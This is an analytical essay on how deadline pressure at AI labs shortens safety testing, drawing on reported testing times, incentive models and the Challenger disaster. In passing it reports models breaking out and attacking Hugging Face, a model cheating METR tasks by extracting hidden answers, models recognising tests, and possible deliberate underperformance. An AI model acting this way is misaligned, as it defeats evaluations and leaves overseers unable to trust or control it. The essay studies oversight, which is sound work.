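Departures are harder to use as evidence of what OpenAI's leaders care about. TNW cites Business Insider's count of twelve executives who left in 2026, and those who left that year included the heads of revenue and applications. To show that safety staff had their own reasons for leaving, one would have to compare their departure rate with that of other staff, and OpenAI publishes neither rate. If 20% of both safety researchers and all researchers leave in a year, the safety departures are little evidence of a safety problem, but if the figures are 45% and 20%, something is probably wrong.

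The 2026 departures had other possible causes. Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, left because of her health. One of Axios's unnamed sources described the wider wave of executive exits as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. A company's allies would be likely to say this, but it could be true of some of those who left. Gizmodo, which otherwise mocks the turnover, concedes there is no direct evidence that OpenAI cut back safety procedures to release products faster.

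Former employees' accounts are better evidence than their departures, because they can describe what happened inside the lab. Leike ran a safety team and complained about the treatment of safety when he left. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve launches, made a related complaint in October 2026, that OpenAI's sprint between launches left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). The two men had different jobs and left more than two years apart, so it is less likely that both were describing one bad manager or one bad month.

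But people who resign in protest are a biased sample, because someone who thought the safety teams were working well had less reason to leave and almost no reason to write about it. Some critics also have competing interests. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation arguing that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its original commitment to safety. According to Tech Brew, it drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. Amodei now runs Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. He wrote the notes while at OpenAI, which makes them more useful than anything he might say today, but they can't cover a merger that happened years after he left.

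In August 2026, Leike repeated to the Financial Times his charge that OpenAI put shiny products ahead of safety. He had worked at Anthropic for two years by then, so his comment on Preparedness is an informed outsider's opinion, unlike his May 2024 statement about Superalignment, which is first-hand evidence.

OpenAI's behaviour since July is the best reason not to assume that the merger weakened safety. In early August, days after the reported end of Preparedness, the company slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and by November it was writing that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". OpenAI would be unlikely to do this if it had merged its safety teams purely to release models faster.

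However, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and politicians and the press were pressing the company to be careful, so it might have paused however its teams were organised. OpenAI has also not disclosed who made the August decision, and the safety teams may have had little to do with it. The attack is also weak evidence against the merger, because TNW reports that the breakout behind it had run for months before anyone caught it, so much of the failure happened under the old arrangement. GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in the week the merger became public, had probably gone through most of its testing under the old arrangement too. OpenAI reported that the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models.

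A proper test would compare the share of problems that the safety teams caught in time before and after the change. Suppose that the models OpenAI released in the year before the merger had 50 serious flaws, and its evaluators found 40 of them before release. Suppose the next year's models had 75, and the evaluators found 45. OpenAI could truthfully announce that its evaluators had found more flaws, but their success rate would have fallen from 80% to 60%, and the number of flaws they missed would have risen from 10 to 30.

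Even this would not prove that the merger was to blame, because newer models may be harder to test. The same figures from a lab that had not merged or dissolved its safety teams would help. If that lab's success rate fell from 80% to 65% over the same two years, most of OpenAI's decline would probably have happened without the merger, which could account for roughly five of the 20 percentage points.

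Nobody can make this calculation today. Outsiders learn about some of the flaws that evaluators missed, usually when something goes wrong, but rarely learn how many the evaluators caught. They also can't see how often the Safety Advisory Group asked for more tests, how often the chief executive overruled it, or how long a worrying result took to reach someone who could act on it. OpenAI could publish most of this without revealing how its models work. Two years of these records from either side of July 2026 would be better evidence than more resignation letters.

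## How much time do AI labs leave for safety testing?

Some testers get fewer than ten days. In 2026 OpenAI gave one outside group four working days with GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. Most published figures on testing time come from journalists or outside evaluators, and not all of them measure the same thing.

### From six months to a few days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, while testers of the newer model o3 had only days (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). They sometimes had less than a week (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). The drop may be smaller than it looks, because the six months covers all the testing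 of GPT-4, while the "days" refers to the time particular staff and outside groups had.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for one week or nearly four months, depending on which tests one counts. A Washington Post report republished by the Sun Journal found that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A member of the Preparedness team confirmed the one-week period and said it was "squeezed" but long enough to finish the tests. The *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes work from early March to late June by more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to get harmful results out of a model. They used several unfinished versions, and some of their work came after the launch.

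Before its week of testing, the Preparedness team rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and agreed on a fallback with OpenAI's leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The fallback was a good idea because it let OpenAI act on a bad result without missing the launch date. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. OpenAI said it would allow more time in future, and the Financial Times report came out the following April.

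The best figures for late 2026 come from outside evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra and narrowed its work to fit, but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a voluntary industry standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and called its evaluation preliminary.

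OpenAI's own staff had longer with Astra than SecureBio did. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that tests over "the past few days" had shown a big advance in hacking ability. It released Astra 27 days later, on 3 September.

| Model | Testing time | Whose tests | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | All testing, as reported | Press report |
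| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | Press report, confirmed by an unnamed OpenAI representative |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Early March to late June | Outside red teamers | Company statement |
| o3 (2025) | Days | Staff and outside groups | Press report |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | At least 27 days | OpenAI's staff, on hacking | Company statement (dates) |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 4 business days | SecureBio, on biology | Outside evaluator's account |
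| Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | 10 business days | METR, on AI research ability | Outside evaluator's account |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has sections on alignment tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. A list of respected testers can reassure readers without showing how long each group had to test the model.

Evaluators can get much longer when their work isn't tied to a release. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to results from unreleased models and interviews with staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, not whether a particular model was safe to release. Outsiders still couldn't check its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic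 in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### How far apart are the releases?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated 24 July 2026, and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September, 60 days later. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, Opus 4.1 on 5 August and Opus 4.5 on 24 November, with gaps of 75 and 111 days.

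The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, 75 days after OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in between. These dates are consistent with the July memo in which OpenAI's research chief said that release cycles had shortened, but they are too few to establish a trend.

Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.1 between the two Opus models, so it averaged one release every 30 days in the 60 days after Opus 5, which left evaluators less time for each model. The 20 business days in AEF-1 take up 28 calendar days, so an outside group that wanted to meet the standard for every model would have to test almost without a break or work on two models at once.

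Each release may also bring a bigger change than it used to. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is right, a model released 60 days after the last one differs from it about as much as a model released after 120 days used to.

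### Which tests can a lab speed up?

Automation works well for tests made up of many separate parts that a computer can mark. If a lab has 10,000 questions about dangerous chemistry to run, doubling the number of chips roughly halves the testing time. Automated tests can also be fairly sophisticated. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari) describes an Anthropic method in which one model plays a user who gradually changes their story over a long conversation. The model being tested fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. People could run this test by hand, but not thousands of times in a week.

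Anthropic warns that AI judges can miss harmful information when they mark a model's answers, prefer longer answers, or pass a dangerous answer because it includes a warning. A person therefore has to check a sample of the marks, which takes longer when the model is new and fails in unfamiliar ways.

AI is also poor at inventing new tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A lab can run its existing tests much faster, but it will therefore still need people to work out how to test for a new danger.

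Trials with human participants are the hardest to shorten. To learn whether a model helps beginners with laboratory work, someone has to watch beginners do it, and that can't be rushed. Hiring twice as many participants makes the result more precise but doesn't produce it sooner. An AI lab can recruit people and book laboratories before the model is ready, as OpenAI did with its evaluators for GPT-4o. This removes the wait before the trial, but in the ten-day case the work with biologists would still take three weeks.

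Experts also need time to break safeguards, because they learn from each failed attack what to try next. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness on each working day. It would find the weakness about 34% of the time in four days, which is how long SecureBio had with Astra, and about 88% of the time in 20 days. More experts or automated attacks would raise the daily chance, so a lab can partly make up for a shorter test. Still, finding no serious weakness in four days is much weaker evidence that none exists than finding none in 20.

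Long agent tasks, in which a model works alone for hours with software tools, take time to run, and their results take time to interpret. METR (2026) tried to measure the longest software tasks, by how long they take people, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the answer. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. Faster computers would have shortened the test runs, but people would still have had to interpret the results.

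A lab should repeat its most important tests on the version it will release. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training has finished. A former technical employee told the Financial Times that releasing a model different from the one tested was bad practice. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* lists a "near-final" checkpoint among the versions tested and warns that the released model's exact scores may differ. A small difference is probably harmless if the model scored far below the danger threshold, but not if it scored just below it. OpenAI did give METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

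Human trials are harder to repeat on a final version than automated tests, so a lab that is short of time will tend to have recent automated results but older results from human trials. The human trials, however, are better evidence of whether the model could help someone cause harm.

### Safety reports that came out after the model

Writing up the results also takes time, and labs have sometimes released the model first. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch. Obsolete reported that in 2025 OpenAI released Deep Research, a web-searching tool, weeks before its safety report. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". In mid-April 2025 Google still hadn't published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the best model available.

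OpenAI and Anthropic did better with their main releases in autumn 2026, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which each had a system card dated the day of release. But six days after Astra came out, OpenAI revised its card's section on alignment, adding that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Customers who read the card on the first day would have got a slightly more favourable impression of the model.

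Outside review can come even later. Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work is dated 11 February 2026, shortly after the model's release, and METR (2026) published its review on 12 March. A review this late can't stop the release, but it can still improve the next report. Anthropic had already revised the February report by 3 March.

OpenAI may have had all its GPT-4o results in May and spent the summer writing, so the late report doesn't prove that the testing was late. But outsiders couldn't check this at the time, and a lab that must publish its report on the day of release has to finish its analysis by then.

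### Can automation make up for the lost time?

The labs reply that they now test faster and start earlier. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in 2025 that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes the plan as automated tests that keep up with frequent model updates, backed by in-depth reviews. By the time of Astra, OpenAI also required a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally, and monitored everything the model did.

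OpenAI had to invent many tests for GPT-4 that developers of later models can run again, so six months of testing in 2023 may have accomplished less than six months would now. Testing during development also gives people time to respond to the results. OpenAI learned of Astra's hacking ability almost four weeks before the release, which is far better than learning of it in the final week.

But fast tests may be getting less informative. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test. Running the test 10,000 times won't reveal this, and more days of testing might not either. METR wrote that ordinary pre-release testing cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because evaluators would need deep access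 to the lab's internal systems. When METR tested o3 in 2025, it had "limited access to information about the model" and could not rule out that the model was deliberately underperforming, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026).

Labs could protect testing time from deadlines by fixing it in advance. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab register each model version with an auditor, then wait before using it internally for anything but safety tests. The wait might be 10 days at first and up to 90 later, because some problems, such as those with many agents or long tasks, take longer to appear as models improve. The auditor could allow exceptions in emergencies. A fixed wait removes most of the incentive to rush tests, though it doesn't guarantee that the tests are good.

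To support their reply, labs could start by publishing when each test began and ended, which version of the model it used and how many hours experts spent on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that covers how labs run them and how the results inform decisions. Outsiders could then tell a thorough two-week evaluation from a thin one.

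Running the fast and slow tests on the same models would give better evidence. Suppose months of expert work on five released models turned up 20 serious problems. Heidecke's claim would look sound if the automated tests had caught 18 of them before release, but if they had caught only 11, the labs would be missing nearly half of what a slower process finds. A lab could make this comparison without delaying a release, because the slow tests can run afterward.

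## Why do deadlines weaken safety decisions?

A deadline reduces the time for testing and also changes how people use the time they have. In the ten-day case, everyone in the lab will know on day ten whether the AI model came out, but they may never find out whether two more days of work on the biology filter would have prevented an attack. Someone who has to work on both the launch and the filter therefore has a good reason to favour the launch.

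### Rewarding the half of the job that shows

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, some easier for their employer to measure than others. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as creative thinking and good writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly, because teachers have limited attention and the bonus would draw it away from untested skills.

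An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by paying less for the tasks that compete with it. If the employer can't measure the task at all, only the second option is possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assumed that people do some work without a bonus, because they like working up to a point. A flat salary can therefore get better results than a bonus that rewards only the measurable part of a job.

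In an AI lab, the release date has the same role as the test score. Promotions and a good reputation with the head of research can reward people for meeting it, just as money can.

A small version of the model shows how strong the effect can be. An engineer puts effort *s* into speed and effort *q* into safety. The lab's rewards are worth *a* for each unit of speed effort and *b* for each unit of safety effort, so the engineer receives *a·s + b·q*. The effort costs the engineer

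(*s*² + *q*²)/2 + *g·s·q*.

The squared terms mean that each extra hour on a task is more tiring than the last. The number *g* is how much work on one task makes the other harder, because both use up the same evenings. The engineer adds effort to each task until the last bit costs as much as it earns:

*a* = *s* + *g·q*

*b* = *q* + *g·s*

Solving these for safety effort gives

*q* = (*b* − *g·a*)/(1 − *g*²).

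The reward for speed, *a*, appears with a minus sign, so raising it lowers safety effort even if the lab doesn't change the reward for safety. The table uses *g* = 0.5.

| Reward for speed (*a*) | Reward for safety (*b*) | Speed effort (*s*) | Safety effort (*q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 |

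When the reward for speed rises from 0.6 to 1.0, safety effort falls by two-thirds, even if the lab values safety as much as before. The lab could restore that effort by raising the reward for safety to 0.8, but it would need safety work it can measure. It can count tests run and reports filed, but rewarding those would probably produce more tests and reports, whether or not they found anything.

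The last row describes someone the lab rewards only for safety. The formula would give a *q* of 0.8, but only with a negative speed effort, meaning that the person works to slow the launch. If we rule that out, *s* is zero and *q* is 0.6, more than four times the safety effort of the engineer under heavy pressure.

### What the model implies about separate teams

Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many tasks between two equally able people. In their model, one person should get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, and only the second person should have strong rewards. This is a good argument for a separate safety team, because the lab can then push its developers hard to meet the date without taking effort away from testing.

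The reporting line matters too. A tester's job description may mention only safety, but if the executive who decides on the tester's promotion is responsible for the launch, the tester also has an incentive to favor speed.

The economists warned that they had exaggerated how freely an employer can divide up work, since quality and output often come from the same task. For example, an engineer who chooses training data affects both the AI model's safety and its release date. Evaluating the model is much easier to assign to someone else.

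The model also leaves out differences in what people know. If an outside evaluator finds only half as much per unit of effort because they don't know how the developers trained the AI model, their effort of 0.60 is worth only 0.30. That is more than the 0.13 of the engineer under heavy pressure, but less than the 0.40 of the engineer under mild pressure. With these invented numbers, separation helps only when the deadline is tight.

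The model also leaves out whether developers cooperate with evaluators. A developer whom the lab rewards mainly for speed gains very little from safety work such as answering an evaluator's questions. The model doesn't cover whether anyone listens to the evaluator's warning, either.

Some work can also improve both speed and safety. A good set of automated tests helps developers fix ordinary faults quickly and may also catch dangerous ones. In the equations, this makes *g* negative. With *g* = −0.5, raising the reward for speed from 0.6 to 1.0 would increase safety effort from 1.20 to 1.47. Deadlines are therefore less of a threat to safety in a lab where more of the safety work also speeds up development.

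### What changes over many releases

The multitask model describes a single choice, but labs release AI models every few months, and people learn from what they got away with last time. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how this can lead to disaster. In its model, an organisation works within three limits, beyond which it goes broke, overworks its staff or has an accident. Managers push to save money and staff look for easier ways to do the job, and both tend to move everyday practice towards the accident limit. People notice rising costs and tiredness every week, but may not know where the accident limit is until they cross it.

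One of Rasmussen's cases was the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. Its officers were hurrying to leave the berth, and the captain assumed the doors were shut because nobody had told him otherwise. The same assumption had done no harm on earlier sailings. Investigators can nearly always find a broken rule after such an accident, but Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises Rasmussen's view that people never follow rules to the letter, so a broken rule explains little.

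A technology company can drift in the same way. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*, a 2019 review by Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, describes an internet start-up that Leslie Perlow and her colleagues followed for 19 months. Fast decisions helped it grow from four students into a $125 million company. Its managers came to believe they had to decide faster and faster to survive, and eventually ignored valid objections because they cared more about deciding quickly than correctly. The company went bankrupt. OpenAI's reported cut in testing time from six months to a few days could be drift of this kind, though better automation explains some of it.

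People can also change how they read a warning. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers see something that shouldn't happen, find a reason to accept it, and treat it as normal when it happens again. They did this with damaged rocket seals before NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger.

Each release without harm looks like evidence that the next one will be safe. Suppose a lab's filter has a flaw that leads to serious harm in one release out of 20. The lab has about a 60% chance of getting through ten releases without any harm. Before the eleventh, reviewers can point to a perfect record, but the risk is still one in 20. A deadline makes this worse because an explanation that allows the launch takes an hour to write, while finding out whether it's true may take weeks. A separate team can fall into the same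 habit if its members have approved the same flaw ten times, so a reviewer who is new to the problem might be more useful than one who reports to a different manager.

Urgent work can also crowd out the work that prevents problems. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, examined why companies struggle to sustain process improvements. A team that stops improving its methods gets more done at first, because its existing tools keep working for a while. Later, more things break, repairs take more time, and the team has even less time for prevention. The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning* adds that defects are easy to see and quick to fix, while better processes take time and may not work. Companies also tend to reward the people who fix urgent problems.

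Kuutila and colleagues' review describes a telecom company where a technical problem needed a company-wide solution. To protect their own budgets, at least 12 teams each made the same cheap patch instead. Each team's decision was reasonable given its budget, but the company paid for the same patch repeatedly.

In an AI lab, prevention work might mean building a new biology test that the lab could reuse for every later model. But the specialist who could build it spends each launch running the old test and explaining the results. An integrated safety team is probably more exposed to this problem, because the head of research can borrow its people when a launch is late. But a separate team that has to review a release every month could also have no time to build new tests.

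### Injuries at companies that just meet their profit forecasts

Some of the best evidence on targets and safety comes from ordinary workplaces. Financial analysts forecast a company's profit, and investors may sell its shares if it falls short. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) used the US workplace safety regulator's injury records for individual shops and factories. They compared firms that met or narrowly beat the forecast, which had probably strained to do so, with firms that missed it or beat it comfortably.

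According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at firms that only just met their targets between 2002 and 2011, compared with about one in 27 at other firms. That is roughly 12% more, or 46 extra injured workers for every 10,000. Firms that only just met their targets also had heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes some spending on safety.

Comparing firms on both sides of the forecast makes this more convincing. If failing companies were simply more dangerous places to work, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the worst injury records, and they didn't. But firms weren't randomly assigned to these groups, and those that barely met their forecasts may have differed in other ways. Ozel described a deliberate trade-off in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (2017), a release from his university,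 saying that managers "might decide to risk injuries". The same figures could also come from managers who asked for more output without thinking about injuries. The multitask model predicts higher injury rates in both cases.

The link was stronger where unions had less of a presence, according to WorkCompCentral's *Study: Struggling to Meet Forecasts May Be Bad for Worker Safety* (2017). One plausible reason is that unions give workers some protection when they object. But *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak. Managers at these firms were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with analysts. So analysts, whose forecasts create the pressure, may also act as a check, perhaps because they ask about safety.

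Workplace injuries are common enough to count, so a factory manager who cuts corners to raise a quarter's profits eventually sees the harm. An AI lab that cuts corners to launch on time may see nothing go wrong for years, even if it has raised the risk of a rare disaster.

### Shortcuts that nobody reports

Some shortcuts are deliberate. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) describes a team that was running late installing software in a new manufacturing plant. The team took a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, by which time its part in the failure would be less obvious. It met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the unplanned shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

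Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, built a mathematical model of how developers choose between admitting they are late and taking a hidden shortcut when they can't meet a deadline with good work. In the model, two developers work for a manager who can't see shortcuts. Each has a probability *p* of getting such a deadline, and neither knows the other's deadline. A developer who is the only one late loses *C* in career prospects. If just one of them takes a shortcut, both lose *Q*₁, because bad software hurts the company's reputation.

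Suppose *C* is 4 and *Q*₁ is 2, and a developer expects their colleague to be honest. The developer loses 4 by admitting to a delay if the colleague is on time and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is 4 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of deadlines that are impossible. Taking a shortcut loses 2. If 40% of deadlines are impossible, the expected loss from honesty is 2.4, so the developer takes the shortcut. At 75%, it falls to 1 and the developer admits the delay. The developer switches to honesty when *p* rises above 1 − *Q*₁/*C*, which is 50% here.

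Austin concluded that managers should set deadlines so tight that people often miss them, because missing one would then carry little stigma. He recommended using a separate, more generous estimate for planning. He also argued that adding slack to deadlines does not always protect quality.

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental tests of the model, with students at a German university. In one experiment, 48 students played the game for 48 rounds with real money at stake, and between 40% and 90% of their deadlines were impossible to meet. Another experiment used real programming tasks. Students took fewer shortcuts when impossible deadlines were common enough, but such deadlines had to be more common than the theory predicted.

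In the model, a developer who expects a colleague to hide delays will be the only one who looks late if they admit their own. Hiding delays is therefore the better choice on a team whose members already expect each other to cut corners, even when deadlines are so tight that many are impossible to meet.

A lab could still use part of Austin's advice by setting an ambitious date for finishing the biology tests and planning the launch around a later one, so that a tester who needs another week doesn't have to delay the launch. Many labs would find this hard, because missing a launch date that customers and investors know about has much worse consequences than missing an internal one. A dangerous AI model also differs from bad software in that much of the harm would fall on strangers. If the staff feel less of the damage, say *Q*₁ = 1, three-quarters of deadlines would have to be impossible before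 they were better off being honest.

### What software studies say about time pressure

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on time pressure in software work, selected from 5,414 sources. Among the quantitative company studies and experiments that measured results, nine papers found that pressure improved efficiency (two of them only up to a point) and two found that it reduced efficiency. Nine papers found that pressure made the quality of the work worse, and three found the opposite. The effect in two of those three was too weak to tell from chance, and the third relied on a simple correlation.

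The reviewers concluded that small to moderate pressure makes developers more efficient, while very high pressure brings no further benefit. They suspected that quality falls largely because people spend less time on the work.

The most encouraging result for safety testing comes from an experiment in which 130 students looked for software defects by hand. Students with less time found fewer defects each, but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that several hurried testers working independently could find about as many defects as unhurried testers with 59% less effort, or 71% more defects with the same effort. Someone would have to sort out the duplicate reports. An AI lab that is short of time might therefore do better with more testers, except on weaknesses that take one person weeks to understand.

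Some tasks don't go faster under pressure. In an experiment on database queries, people with less time worked no faster and got fewer queries right. At another telecom company, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of all defects and 70% of algorithm defects, in which the developer had chosen a wrong or inefficient method. Judging an ambiguous biology score is probably more like designing an algorithm than ticking off a list of features.

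Schedule pressure also affects testing more than earlier work because testing comes last. If training in the ten-day case finishes four days late and the launch date doesn't change, the testers have six days. In a survey about software reviews, the 226 respondents cited time pressure more often than any other obstacle.

Time pressure doesn't always keep people quiet. Kuutila and colleagues cite one experiment in which people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news, and another in which they were less likely to continue a failing project. But a study of real testing work found that developers and testers communicated less when they were short of time. Experiments also can't easily reproduce the fear of delaying a launch that the whole company is waiting for.

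Many of the experiments used students and short tasks, and researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish. Most of the simulation and cost models in the review assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work, partly because errors have to be fixed later. A software company can usually fix them after release, but an AI lab can't undo the harm if someone has already used its model to make a weapon. Deadlines for reviewing new drugs may therefore be a closer comparison.

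The review describes two promising remedies. In an eye-tracking experiment on choosing software, people under time pressure paid less attention to details and felt less confident. They searched for information best when they were short of time and had to justify their choice in writing. At a large software company, managers followed several weeks of development with buffer periods, when coding stopped and nobody had assigned tasks. Teams with these buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates.

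An AI lab could ask for written reasons and add a buffer before each release without changing who reports to whom. But if the executive who wants the launch also controls the buffer, that executive will probably cut it first when training finishes late.

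## What did the shuttle and 737 MAX accidents show about safety offices?

NASA had safety offices when it lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Boeing had employees who checked the 737 MAX airliner on behalf of the US aviation regulator before two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. In all three cases, somebody inside the organisation had seen at least part of the danger before anyone died, but the flights went ahead.

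### Challenger's launch schedule

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which meant flying often. One early plan called for a launch every week. NASA flew only nine missions in 1985, but it was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 missions it had scheduled for 1986.

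The strain was easy to see at Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where NASA prepared the shuttles. Many contract staff there had worked 72 hours a week or longer. Challenger needed about 300 parts, and technicians took 45 of them from other shuttles. Three weeks before the Challenger accident, fatigue contributed to a serious incident involving another shuttle's liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned lift-off.

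Flights also came too close together for NASA to learn from one before approving the next. It held Challenger's readiness review on 15 January 1986, while the previous mission was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found damage to that mission's O-rings, the rubber seals between the sections of each booster rocket. An AI lab that releases a model every month could approve the next one before studying how customers misused the last.

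The pressure to launch came from NASA's own schedule and its promises to customers. The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pushed for the launch.

### The night before the launch

Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time on 28 January. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared the cold would make the O-rings too stiff to seal in time. The worst leak of hot gas past the seals had happened on the coldest launch to date, when the seals were at 53°F (12°C). In a teleconference with NASA the evening before, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at least that warm.

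The Rogers Commission took testimony from the people on the call. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, challenged Thiokol's reasoning, and George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by it. Their doubts about the data were reasonable, because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly thought the cold had made the leak much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger.

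Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they realised nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that a booster was ready. That evening, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Uncertainty about the seals, usually a reason to wait, became a reason to launch. An AI lab would make the same mistake in the ten-day case if it asked the tester to prove that the model could help a beginner make a weapon.

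A veto is much less effective when the people who hold it depend on someone who wants to go ahead. Thiokol's engineers had found the problem and reported it to NASA's booster managers. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over the contractor's objection, which gave Thiokol something close to a veto. Its managers could have stopped the launch by repeating their first recommendation, but NASA was their customer and plainly wanted a different one.

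The warning also didn't reach the top of NASA. At about 11.30 that night, Mulloy and his boss, Stanley Reinartz, called the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. They discussed the ships that would collect the used boosters but didn't mention the argument over the seals, which Mulloy considered settled at his level. William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, heard at 5 am that Thiokol had raised a concern and then resolved it. He told the commission that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

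### Safety offices that answered to the people they checked

No safety staff took part in the teleconference, because nobody thought to invite them. None sat on the Mission Management Team, which made the key decisions during the countdown. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

The commission found that Marshall Space Flight Center and Kennedy Space Center had both put their safety offices under the organisations those offices were supposed to check. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Most of Kennedy's safety offices reported to supervisors responsible for getting the shuttles ready to fly. At headquarters, NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety and a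 staff of 20. Two of them worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

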